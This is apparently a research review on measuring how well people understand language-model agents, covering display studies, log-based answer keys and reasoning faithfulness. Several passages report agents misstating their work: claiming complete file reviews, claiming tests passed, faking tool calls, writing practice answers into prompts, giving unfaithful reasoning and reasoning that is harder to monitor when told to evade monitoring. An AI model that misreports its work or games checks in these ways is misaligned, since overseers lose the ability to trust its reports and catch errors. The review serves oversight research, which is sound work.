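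A weak link also makes it hard to show that a display improves performance by improving awareness. In the driving-simulator study mentioned earlier, awareness scores correlated at 0.44 with avoiding crashes, so they accounted for 19% of the variation between drivers. If that correlation is causal, a display that raises awareness by half a standard deviation, a substantial gain, should raise performance by about 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.22 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about 325 people in each of two groups, which is more than most studies of professionals could recruit.

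A study of 24 or 34 people can therefore find a clear gain in awareness but no significant gain in performance, even if the display improves both. The lack of a significant performance gain is weak evidence against the display, but the awareness gain does not establish that performance improved.

### Why the results disagree

The operator's role explains some of the disagreement. An agent's reasons are most useful to someone who has to decide whether to accept its proposal, and several studies of such decisions found benefits. People who only watch an agent have less use for its reasons, and the studies of them also had little performance to measure. But the nuclear crews were supervisors in all three experiments, so their role alone cannot explain why the displays stopped helping in the third.

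Where the information appears may matter more. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays in the third nuclear experiment drew operators' attention away from the process. In the component-level experiments, much of the information appeared next to the equipment it described, and the maritime displays were designed to overlay the system's analysis on the traffic picture. The results of both programmes are consistent with an effect of placement but don't establish one, because the component-level experiments also used some dedicated screens and neither programme compared the same information in two places.

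Transparency helped both the nuclear crews and the navigators in some conditions, so it can be useful to experts. But expertise may still make student experiments a poor guide to professional work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested a related theory on expert nuclear operators in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. The theory predicts that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at coping when the automation fails. They did not find this trade-off. The aviators are a less clear case, because they were experts at flying but had only just learned the desktop task and its assistant.

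The navigators took longer when they could see the system's reasoning. The students in the 2024 experiment, who had at most 25 seconds to choose a vehicle, decided faster with the fuller display, which showed how the agent had calculated its advice. Under time pressure, showing a calculation can save time if operators would otherwise have to do it themselves, but explaining a decision they already understand only gives them more to read.

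Much of the disagreement about awareness probably comes from how researchers measured it. The nuclear crews rated their own awareness or answered questions about the process, and at least one of the aviators' projection questions was about the next workload prompt. In the one study that compared SAGAT with SART on the same people, the two measures produced different results. These results cannot show whether professionals consistently gain or lose awareness of an agent when a display reveals more about it.

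An experiment could separate the two main explanations for the nuclear results. Three groups of crews would supervise the same agent during a plant start-up. The first group would see information about the agent's actions beside the equipment it was operating, the second would see the same information on a separate screen, and the third would not see it at all. The researchers would ask separate questions about the agent and the plant, and stage process deviations unrelated to the agent. If only the second group missed more deviations than the third, the layout would be the cause. If both informed groups missed more, following the agent would be drawing attention away from the plant, and moving the information would not solve the problem.

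## Establishing the right answers for a language-model agent

In a simulator, researchers can usually look up the right answer. But a language-model agent works in folders, inboxes and websites that researchers may not control, and it has no stored list of motives for them to read. It produces a lot of text about itself, including plans, progress notes, reasoning and a closing report. This text is also the agent's output and can be wrong, even though it would be convenient to use as an answer key.

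Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy up its customer database. The agent finds old records it could delete, and the researcher pauses the task. The researcher might ask the user whether the agent has made a backup and what it will do with the records. Once the agent has acted, the researcher might also ask why it did so. The correct answers to these questions have to come from different kinds of evidence.

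### State: what the agent has done

The backup question has a definite answer in the log of tool calls, which are the commands and file operations the model requests. The software around the model normally keeps this log, unlike the report, which the model writes itself.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' plans, logs and final reports from a collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions, so a reader could not use them to answer most questions about what an agent had done. This does not show that the agents were misleading anyone, because a short report has to leave most actions out.

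An agent's plan is not a safe substitute for a log of its actions. In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log, agents skipped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. This figure is rough because a language model extracted the plans from the agents' prose. In a hand-checked sample, about one in five of the steps it listed were not in the text, which could make the figure too high. The figure could also be too low, because a step counted as done if the agent took any action of the same broad type, even if it edited the wrong file.

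The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55). Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed this result. Part of the correlation may still come from the measure itself, because a log with few types of action will match both the plan and the report poorly.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how often the reports were false. Their automated check found no support in the log for 35.3% of claims, but it matched hand coding on only 56% of a sample of 99 and erred in the agents' favour. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files.

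Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Of the reports from those runs, 80.4% were misleading, with 52.8% claiming a complete review and 27.5% not mentioning the unread files. The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading, so these rates may not apply to ordinary work.

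Users encounter the same problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' accounts of failures in delegated tasks. Agents misstated their own actions in 10.3% of these reported failures and their surroundings in 3.2%. The percentages do not show how often agents make such misstatements overall, because they cover only reported failures.

Even with a log, researchers need a rule for turning events into answers. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. Under this lenient rule, 17.8% of the runs that counted as reading every file still read less than half of the lines. The question "Has the agent read the customer list?" could therefore have two defensible answers, so "Has the agent opened the customer list?" is easier to score.

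Other questions, such as whether a task is finished, depend on the state of the files or database. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested agents on simulated customer-service tasks and required them to label the current stage in every message to the customer. The researchers determined each correct label by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and reading the environment's state before looking at the agent's label.

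In the middle of a task, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage only 5.8% to 11.5% of the time. The newer GPT-6 Astra was right every time mid-task, once the researchers removed formatting that hid its labels from their scoring program. But after tasks were complete, it was right only 48.1% of the time. An agent that reports accurately at one stage may therefore be unreliable at another.

Wang and colleagues could not tell from the environment whether an agent was still gathering information or was ready to act, so they accepted either label for the period before the first action. Researchers who write probes should likewise merge any answer options that their evidence cannot distinguish.

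Final files can mislead too, because an agent may delete or overwrite them. In the security tests in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), independent file histories showed what had run when the final files and the agent's report did not. Agents may also falsify the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of fake tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The safest answer key is a record that separate software keeps and the agent cannot edit.

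### Reasoning: whether the stated reason is the real one

Suppose the agent asks for permission to delete the records. In its reasoning text, the intermediate thinking it writes before acting, it says it is asking because some of the records are less than a year old. The log shows that the agent wrote this, but not that the records' age caused it to ask.

Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it accurately reflects what drove the model's answer. In the usual test, they plant a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer. If removing the hint changes the model's answer, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 on models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), they found faithfulness rates as low as 25%.

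*Lie to Me* (2026) extended this work to a wider range of models and found that the result depends heavily on the scoring method. A language-model judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a second method, based partly on matching text patterns, rated 82.6% as faithful. Models were less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules. They also acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, so a researcher who reads only the answers will miss some of the causes that the models wrote down in their reasoning.

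These tests show that a stated reason needs checking before it can serve as the answer to a "why" probe. The percentages do not measure how often an agent's stated reasons are wrong, because the tests mostly use short questions with a single planted cause, while an agent on a long task responds to many influences at once.

Reasoning text is still valuable evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring it for misbehaviour could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But it may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, a finding based largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 to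 be much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

#### What interpretability tools can add

Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activity instead of its writing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe this activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must have preserved.

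Such descriptions revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. But they can contain false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, for example, a description may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right and that claims repeated at neighbouring points in the text were more likely to be true.

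A description of a model's internal state does not establish what caused its action. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three interpretability tools, including Fraser-Taliente and colleagues', helped an AI system predict how a change to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone. Their outputs usually mentioned both the changed feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely linked them. For changes that did affect behaviour, descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

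In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable and that Anthropic already used tools for this in its monitoring, but that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Researchers running a probe study can use these tools to find possible reasons for an agent's actions to test, but not to establish the right answers.

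#### Changing the input and running the agent again

Karvonen and colleagues established causes by experiment. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that returns a random number, evidently because the names of the code's two inputs misled it. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

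The same method works for the agent that asked about the customer records. Suppose the company's instructions also tell it to check before deleting customer data. The researcher restores the situation just before the agent asked and runs it 30 times in each of three versions:

| Version | Runs in which the agent asks permission |
|---|---|
| Original | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| All the recent records replaced with old ones | 20 of 30 (67%) |
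| Instruction to check removed | 3 of 30 (10%) |

In this constructed case, the instruction had a large effect and the age of the records had little or none, despite what the agent wrote. Karvonen and colleagues counted a change as a true cause if it moved the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and as a false one if it moved the rate by at most 15, and they left out cases in between. These thresholds give clear questions, but 30 runs are too few to measure small effects precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the records' age runs from a 27-point fall to a 20-point rise.

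The researcher must change one thing at a time, and should also reword the prompt without changing its meaning, since trivial differences in phrasing can change some behaviour. Removing one cause will have no effect if another is enough to produce the same behaviour. For example, if either recent records or the instruction would be enough to make the agent ask, the researcher would have to remove both to see a change.

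Even a well-designed rerun shows only what generally influences the agent in that situation, not what happened inside it on the occasion the user saw. Researchers can word a probe to match this evidence by asking "Would the agent usually have asked without the company's instruction?" instead of "Why did the agent ask?"

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a similar question to evaluate explanations. A predictor forecasts a model's answer to a changed question, first without an explanation of its original answer and then with one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase design with people as well as language models. People may improve partly because they get a second try, so a control group should make both forecasts without an explanation.

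#### Three ways to handle a "why" probe

| Choice | Correct answer in the example | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Score against the stated reason | Some records are recent | Whether the user read and remembers the agent's account |
| Score against a tested reason | The company told it to check | Whether the user knows what affects the agent's behaviour |
| Drop the question | None | Nothing about the agent's reasoning |

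Scoring users' answers against the agent's stated reason takes little work and suits a study of whether a screen is readable. But if the agent wrongly cites the age of the records as its reason, a user who believes it would gain a point, and a user who correctly suspects that the age made no difference would lose one. Researchers who score this way should report the result as knowledge of the agent's explanation.

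Testing the reason for an agent's action is worth the expense when users need to know how the agent will behave in other cases. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost about $1 to $2 each, but they used mostly ordinary conversations, and rerunning an agent with a long history will often cost more. If the researcher cannot rerun the agent, or no single change has a clear effect, dropping the question is better than scoring users against a guess.

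### Projection: what the agent may do next

A language-model agent can act differently each time it runs from the same starting point. Even with the original code, Gemma avoided its mistake in four of 30 responses. A user's forecast that the database agent will probably ask permission may therefore have been good even if the agent deletes the records instead.

The researcher can save the files, the conversation and the tool results when the agent is paused, then restart the agent many times from that point. Each restart needs its own copy of the environment so that changes from one run don't affect another. The researcher then sorts the results into the answer options the user saw and compares the user's forecast with how often each option occurred.

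Suppose that in 20 restarts the agent asks permission 14 times, proceeds five times and stops once. The frequencies are 70%, 25% and 5%. If pᵢ is the probability the user gave to option i, and fᵢ is its frequency in the restarts, the squared distance between them is

D = Σ(pᵢ − fᵢ)²

A user who forecasts 80%, 15% and 5% scores (0.10)² + (0.10)² + 0² = 0.02. Lower is better, and the worst possible score is 2.

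| Forecast | Ask | Proceed | Stop | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the frequencies | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.02 |
| Certain that it will ask | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.155 |
| No idea | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.22 |
| Certain that it will proceed | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.055 |

Scoring the first forecast against a single run would be much less informative. The forecast would score 0.065 if the agent happened to ask and 1.365 if it proceeded, although the user's knowledge would be the same in both cases. Averaging scores over many situations would reduce this noise, but a typical study has time for only a few probes per person.

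The restarts have sampling error too. If the agent asks in 14 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its probability of asking is about 48% to 85%. If the agent's true probabilities were 70%, 25% and 5%, a perfect forecast would still have an average squared distance of about 0.022 from the results of 20 restarts. The test therefore can't distinguish the forecast that scored 0.02 from a perfect one. With 100 restarts, the average for a perfect forecast would fall to about 0.004.

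Users who dislike percentages can instead say how many times out of 20 they expect each result. As in the earlier prediction tests, researchers should also compare users' scores with the score of a forecast based only on the agent's usual behaviour.

### Cost and side effects

If 30 people each supervise their own task and face four projection probes, 20 restarts per probe come to 2,400 runs. Each run can end as soon as the agent commits to one of the answer options, which saves a lot of money on a long task. Showing everyone the same four saved moments would also save money, since it needs only 80 restarts. But participants would then be forecasting an agent on a task they had not delegated themselves, so the results would be weaker evidence of what they know about their own agents.

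Restarting an agent 20 times with access to real accounts could send 20 emails or place 20 orders. The researcher should use copies of the files and test accounts, or have the software intercept each consequential tool call before it takes effect. If the software intercepts a call to delete the records, the researcher can count that run as "proceeds". But if the forecast is about what happens after the deletion, the copy has to return a realistic result.

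An outside website may have changed between the pause and the restart, and the provider may have updated the model. Researchers should therefore run the restarts soon after the pause, record the model version and save any outside information the agent had received.

An agent may also behave differently in a copy that looks artificial. For example, it may ask permission more or less often if it recognises that a customer database is fake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude showed more signs of suspecting a test in evaluation transcripts than in real use, and fewer when they made the inputs more realistic. Before relying on the frequencies, the researcher can check whether the agent's first actions in the copy resemble those in the user's own environment.

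## Whether plans and action records help users follow an agent

Users of a language-model agent rarely have anything like a researcher's answer key. They usually see a plan, which lists the steps the agent intends to take, and a trace, which records its actions, their results and its comments. Developers show these so that users can follow the agent and catch its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in three studies of Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that uses a web browser, files and code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

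### Errors that users missed

In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once. It had to put a pizza in an online cart, find every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan before the agent started, read the trace, watch the browser and take control of it. Of the 31 attempts that ran to completion, 16 produced a wrong result.

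The aquarium task went worst, with ten wrong results out of 12. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three found the right answer. In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for side dishes and read in the trace that the cart held three items, when it held two. A probe about the agent's state ("How many items are in the cart now?") would have exposed this false belief.

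Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back". For the second study, the researchers therefore wrote three kinds of summary by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots.
- A specification listed what the user's request required and whether the agent had done it. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

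Participants saw finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. The full trace remained available.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

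Each summary came with its own set of tasks, so the specification may have done best partly because its errors were easier to spot. People also spent longer on it and went back to the full trace more often than with the other two summaries.

The participants' explanations help explain why the flowchart did badly. Six people who accepted wrong answers said the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps and still carry one out badly, and a flowchart of the sequence won't show the error.

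### More confidence, but no more errors caught

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement and assumption now linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. They had about five minutes for each answer, and half the answers were wrong.

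| Measure | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper does not report how many wrong answers participants caught, but the averages it gives for each kind of judgement imply that they caught the same number with either display. The two extra correct judgements were on right answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace.

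The confidence ratings are more worrying, because people using the redesigned display were about as sure of the wrong answers they accepted as of the right ones. With the ordinary trace, they were less sure of the wrong answers, so their doubt could have prompted another check. The standardised increase in confidence was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.88), but its size is uncertain because it rests on 11 missed errors per display.

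The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have reassured people. A follow-up study could test this by showing the same requirements without the ticks.

Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task again themselves. Someone who looks up the ticket prices can reject a wrong answer without learning anything from either display, so this checking may have hidden a real difference between the two displays. Several participants said they would not make that effort in everyday use. A researcher could record which websites people visit and separately analyse the judgements of those who relied on the display. That comparison would be imperfect, because people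 probably redo the tasks they find most suspicious.

### Reviewing the plan and watching the agent work

Users can also try to prevent errors by reviewing the plan before the agent acts. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gaole He and colleagues, *Plan-Then-Execute*, which examined trust and team performance with agents used as daily assistants. It found that involving users in planning did not produce appropriate trust. Trust and performance do not measure what users know, so this result cannot show whether reviewing the plan helped them understand the agent's state, reasoning or next action.

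One plausible reason for the result is that many errors come from choices that are not in the plan. In the aquarium task, the agent only discovered that it could not find a price once it was on the website, and then decided to estimate it. Agents also skip many of their planned steps, as described in the previous section. A user who remembers the plan may therefore have an outdated idea of what the agent is doing.

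Many browser agents show their text beside a live view of the browser. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on websites with manipulative designs, eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. This suggests that people lose track of the agent's state even when everything is visible, though the evidence comes only from participants' own reports.

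Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of several ways of overseeing computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen. The choice of strategy had a larger effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on their ability to correct them. Both measure outcomes rather than what users know about the agent. Suppose that users face ten bad actions under one strategy and correct five, while under another they face four and correct two. The second strategy is safer because it lets through two bad actions instead of five. But users corrected half of the bad actions in both cases, so there is no sign that they followed the agent any better. Researchers should report both how many bad actions occurred and how many of them users corrected.

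### Looking up facts in a finished run

Two recent displays helped people answer questions about what an agent had done. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested *AgentGUI*, a viewer that separates an agent's record into views of its activity, timing, files and terminal commands. Eight participants each examined two finished runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the agent's standard viewer. The agent had trained an image classifier in one run and tried to improve a prompt for answering medical questions in the other. Participants answered 14 or 15 questions per run about what the agent did overall, how long each part took, what files it produced, what it did in the terminal and what went wrong.

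The eight participants answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the standard viewer (p = 0.031), and took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 (p = 0.023). Part of the accuracy gain comes from one participant who scored 50% with the standard viewer, while the other seven averaged about 84%.

Both viewers contained the same categories of information, but some answers took more work to get from the standard one. For example, AgentGUI draws a timeline of the run, while users of the standard viewer have to work out durations from message timestamps. All eight people answered the timing questions faster with AgentGUI, by 59 seconds on average.

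The record stayed open throughout the quiz, which included guidance on where to find the relevant information. Zhao and colleagues describe the study as measuring support for "trajectory comprehension and information lookup". It therefore tests how quickly people can find facts about an agent, and does not show what they would know without looking. The runs were already over, and none of the five question types concerned a future action.

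One of the runs would suit a harder test. In that run, the agent broke its instructions by writing answers to the practice questions into its prompt, which scored 100% on those questions but only 42% on the real test. As in the cockpit studies, a researcher could start by asking people an open question, such as whether they would accept this result.

Even with complete records of finished runs, Zhao and colleagues had to correct the answer key. They dropped one question because it had no correct answer and accepted a second answer to two others.

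*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit with VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's actions as a branching diagram. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs. Each person saw five runs in VibeTrace and five as ordinary text output. Accuracy was 95% with VibeTrace and 76% with the text. Average response time was 44 seconds with VibeTrace and 100 seconds with the text.

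The questions covered what the agent had done, where an error had occurred and what had caused it. The first two kinds concern the agent's past states. The third comes closer to its reasoning, but a failure often has a cause other than the agent's motive. A user could know that a web search failed because the search service limits the number of requests, and still not know why the agent chose to search. VibeTrace also marks failed actions in red, so finding an error may require little understanding. As with AgentGUI, participants could consult the record while they answered, and none of the questions were about what the agent would do next.

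### Feeling informed about a long run

In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied people returning to longer pieces of work. Their display shows an agent's research as a tree of the directions it pursued, postponed or ruled out, linked to the papers, experiments and other items it produced. Fourteen researchers each supplied two research questions. The agent worked on each for an average of 84 minutes and produced about 170 items. Participants then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel and a file viewer, spending about 20 minutes on each.

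The median rating for how well people could tell what the agent had decided and why was 6.0 on a seven-point scale with Atlas and 3.8 with the ordinary workspace. All 14 participants preferred Atlas for this. Median NASA-TLX workload was also lower with Atlas, at 8.8 out of 20 compared with 12.0. The chat panel contained the same rejected directions as the tree, but participants had trouble finding them in a long text. However, the runs in the ordinary workspace happened to be larger, averaging 190 items compared with 151, which may explain some of the difference in workload.

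These results show how well people felt they understood the agent's state and reasoning. The study did not check whether they were right, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish better verification. Given the Magentic-UI result, this is a serious gap, because a clearer display can make people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programming tasks with planted defects, distinguishes perceived oversight (how carefully and successfully people think they checked) from behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and dealt with the defect). The controlled comparison of Atlas measured only perceived oversight.

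The study could have included an objective test that asked participants to name a direction the agent had ruled out and explain why it was ruled out. The average run included six such directions. But the answers would have been checked against the agent's own account. Suh and colleagues also instructed the agent to list two or three postponed alternatives when it chose a direction, unless only one path was plausible. Some alternatives in the tree may therefore be there because the agent had to list something, and a user who could name them would not necessarily understand how the agent had decided.

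Six participants later used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One concluded from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. This is a single case, but the tree corrected a false belief, which is better evidence of awareness than a high rating.

### Showing how the steps fit together

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what people knew about an agent's run and whether they caught its errors. Twenty regular users of agents watched replays of office tasks, such as screening job applicants or sorting news articles. Every replay contained an error made by the agent or by whoever had written its instructions. In some sessions, participants had a chat window with a progress list and could open the agent's output. In others, they also had a graph showing each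 step's inputs and outputs and how data flowed between steps.

| Measure | Chat only | Chat and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Main steps identified | 78% | 94% |
| Tools identified | 66% | 84% |
| Questions about the process answered correctly | 57% | 82% |
| Correct judgement of whether the task had succeeded | 7 of 23 sessions | 15 of 23 sessions |

The first three measures concern what the agent did and how it organised the work. They favour the graph because it shows the steps, and Wu and colleagues do not report hiding it while people answered. The last measure is fairer because neither display indicated that anything was wrong. It also provides the best evidence in these studies that a display can help users catch errors.

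The graph's benefit seemed to depend on the kind of error. In the news task, the instructions had mixed up which articles should go to the team's chat channel and which to a spreadsheet. Five of six people with the graph noticed this, compared with one of six without it. In the hiring task, the agent had accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe. The graph showed the screening steps correctly, but nothing in it suggested that the place was fictional. Only three of six people with the graph caught the error, compared with two of six without it. With so few people per task, these differences are only suggestive.

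A third task required the agent to save books to three sheets of a spreadsheet. One participant saw two branches in the graph, remembered the request and pointed out that the third was missing. This kind of error is hard to see in a trace because a trace lists what the agent did, and the reader has to remember what it should have done. Wu and colleagues also found that people judged correctly in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they compared sources, such as the request and the output, but in only one of the ten in which they just looked at the output. Participants chose how to check, so part of this difference may be due to more careful people making more comparisons.

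The studies suggest that both long and short accounts of a run can fail to inform users. People skip long ones. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several of the software practitioners interviewed said they did not always read an agent's reasoning closely because doing so took too much time or there was too much information. One said that following it too closely made a user "more of a maintainer of AI". A short account takes less effort to read, but it can be entirely true and still leave out the one step the agent executed badly.

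A display organised around the user's requirements might avoid both problems by showing people which details to check. The specification did best in the second Magentic-UI study, and the participant in the book task noticed the missing branch by comparing the graph with the request. But the third Magentic-UI study, the most direct test of this idea, found no increase in errors caught. Such a display may work only if requirements are marked as met based on something other than the agent's own account.

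### When looking things up is enough

Yan and colleagues argue that displays for coding agents should be organised around "information seeking rather than exhaustive monitoring". The experts who tried VibeTrace typically started in the chat, used the overview to find the relevant part of the run and then opened its details, instead of following every step. On this view, people use a trace to look things up, so testing their memory of it would not show whether it helps them.

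Open-record tests are reasonable when someone is reviewing finished work, because a user who needs to know which file the agent changed can look it up. A display that cuts that search from 100 seconds to 44 is useful. The reasoning behind real-time probes is similar.

But users will look something up only if they realise there is something to check. In the AgentGUI and VibeTrace experiments, the researchers supplied the questions. The aquarium users had to notice for themselves that a price was an estimate, and half did not. Suh and colleagues make the same point about long runs, where part of the reviewer's job is to find the decisions that deserve attention. Researchers could test a reference display more fairly by recording which problems users raise before asking them about specific facts.

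Being able to look things up also helps users less while the agent is still working. Suppose the agent tidying the customer database asks for permission to delete old records, but its backup failed ten minutes earlier. The trace shows the failure, and a user who knows about it will refuse. A user who thinks the backup succeeded has no reason to open the trace and may approve the deletion. Asking both users "Did the backup succeed?" with the trace open would not show which of them already knew, because both would look up the answer.

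The researchers who tested AgentGUI, VibeTrace, Atlas, Magentic-UI and Wu and colleagues' graph did not ask people to predict what the agent would do next. In most of the tests, the agent had finished before the questions began. It was still working in the first Magentic-UI study, but the researchers scored only the results. To find out whether these displays support projection, researchers would have to stop an agent partway through a task and ask users what it will do next, first with the trace hidden and then with it open. If users could answer only with the trace open, they could find the information they needed but had not been following the agent.

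## Whether reading a model's reasoning improves understanding or only trust

Many AI assistants show their reasoning text, or a summary of it, alongside the answer. Reading it could help users understand how the model reached the answer, notice errors in the reasoning, or decide how much to trust the answer. Researchers who measure only one of these outcomes can infer little about the other two.

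Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, counting from the day after purchase. A customer who bought a coat on 10 March asks an assistant for the last day to return it. The assistant correctly answers 9 April, but its reasoning treats March as having 30 days and counts the day of purchase, and these two errors cancel out. One reader can repeat every step and still miss both errors. Another remembers that March has 31 days and rejects the correct answer. A third skips the reasoning and trusts the answer because it matches the return deadline printed on the receipt.

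### Errors inserted into moral reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured error detection and trust separately. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture and description of a social situation, followed by an AI system's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also varied whether the verdict matched the dataset's label. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

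| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Trust if the verdict matched the label (1 to 7) | Trust if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Trust depended more on the verdict than on the reasoning. People trusted a system that contradicted itself but reached the expected verdict (3.10) more than one that reasoned soundly but reached the other verdict (1.97). Across all participants, trust correlated at 0.82 with agreement and at −0.45 with reporting an error. The link with agreement is partly justified, because someone who thinks a moral verdict is wrong has good reason not to want more like it.

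Disagreement between the verdict and the label also made people more likely to report errors, but not clearly better at finding them. When the two matched, 55% of people reported an error in contradictory reasoning and 4% reported one in sound reasoning. When they did not match, those rates were 82% and 27%. The gap between the rates hardly changed, rising from 51 to 55 percentage points.

Missing steps were hardest to detect, perhaps because some readers thought those steps were too obvious to state. Readers who missed an inserted error of any type trusted the system almost as much as those who read sound reasoning (3.12 compared with 3.23). Confident wording reduced error reports from 47.0% to 40.5% without changing trust. These percentages appear to include reports about sound reasoning, so part of the drop may have been in false alarms.

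Participants answered a direct question about errors before rating their trust, so they, like the pilots in the simulator studies, probably noticed more than they would have unprompted.

### Six ways to present the reasoning

The form of the reasoning may affect how well people can check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six forms in a study of 50 people recruited through university classes. They took arithmetic, factual and logic problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every form, inserted a single error into some of the solutions, and asked participants to locate it.

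| Form | Preferred overall | Located the inserted error | Reported an error in sound reasoning | Willingness to rely on it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 |
| Step by step | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 |
| Subproblems solved in order | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 |
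| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 |

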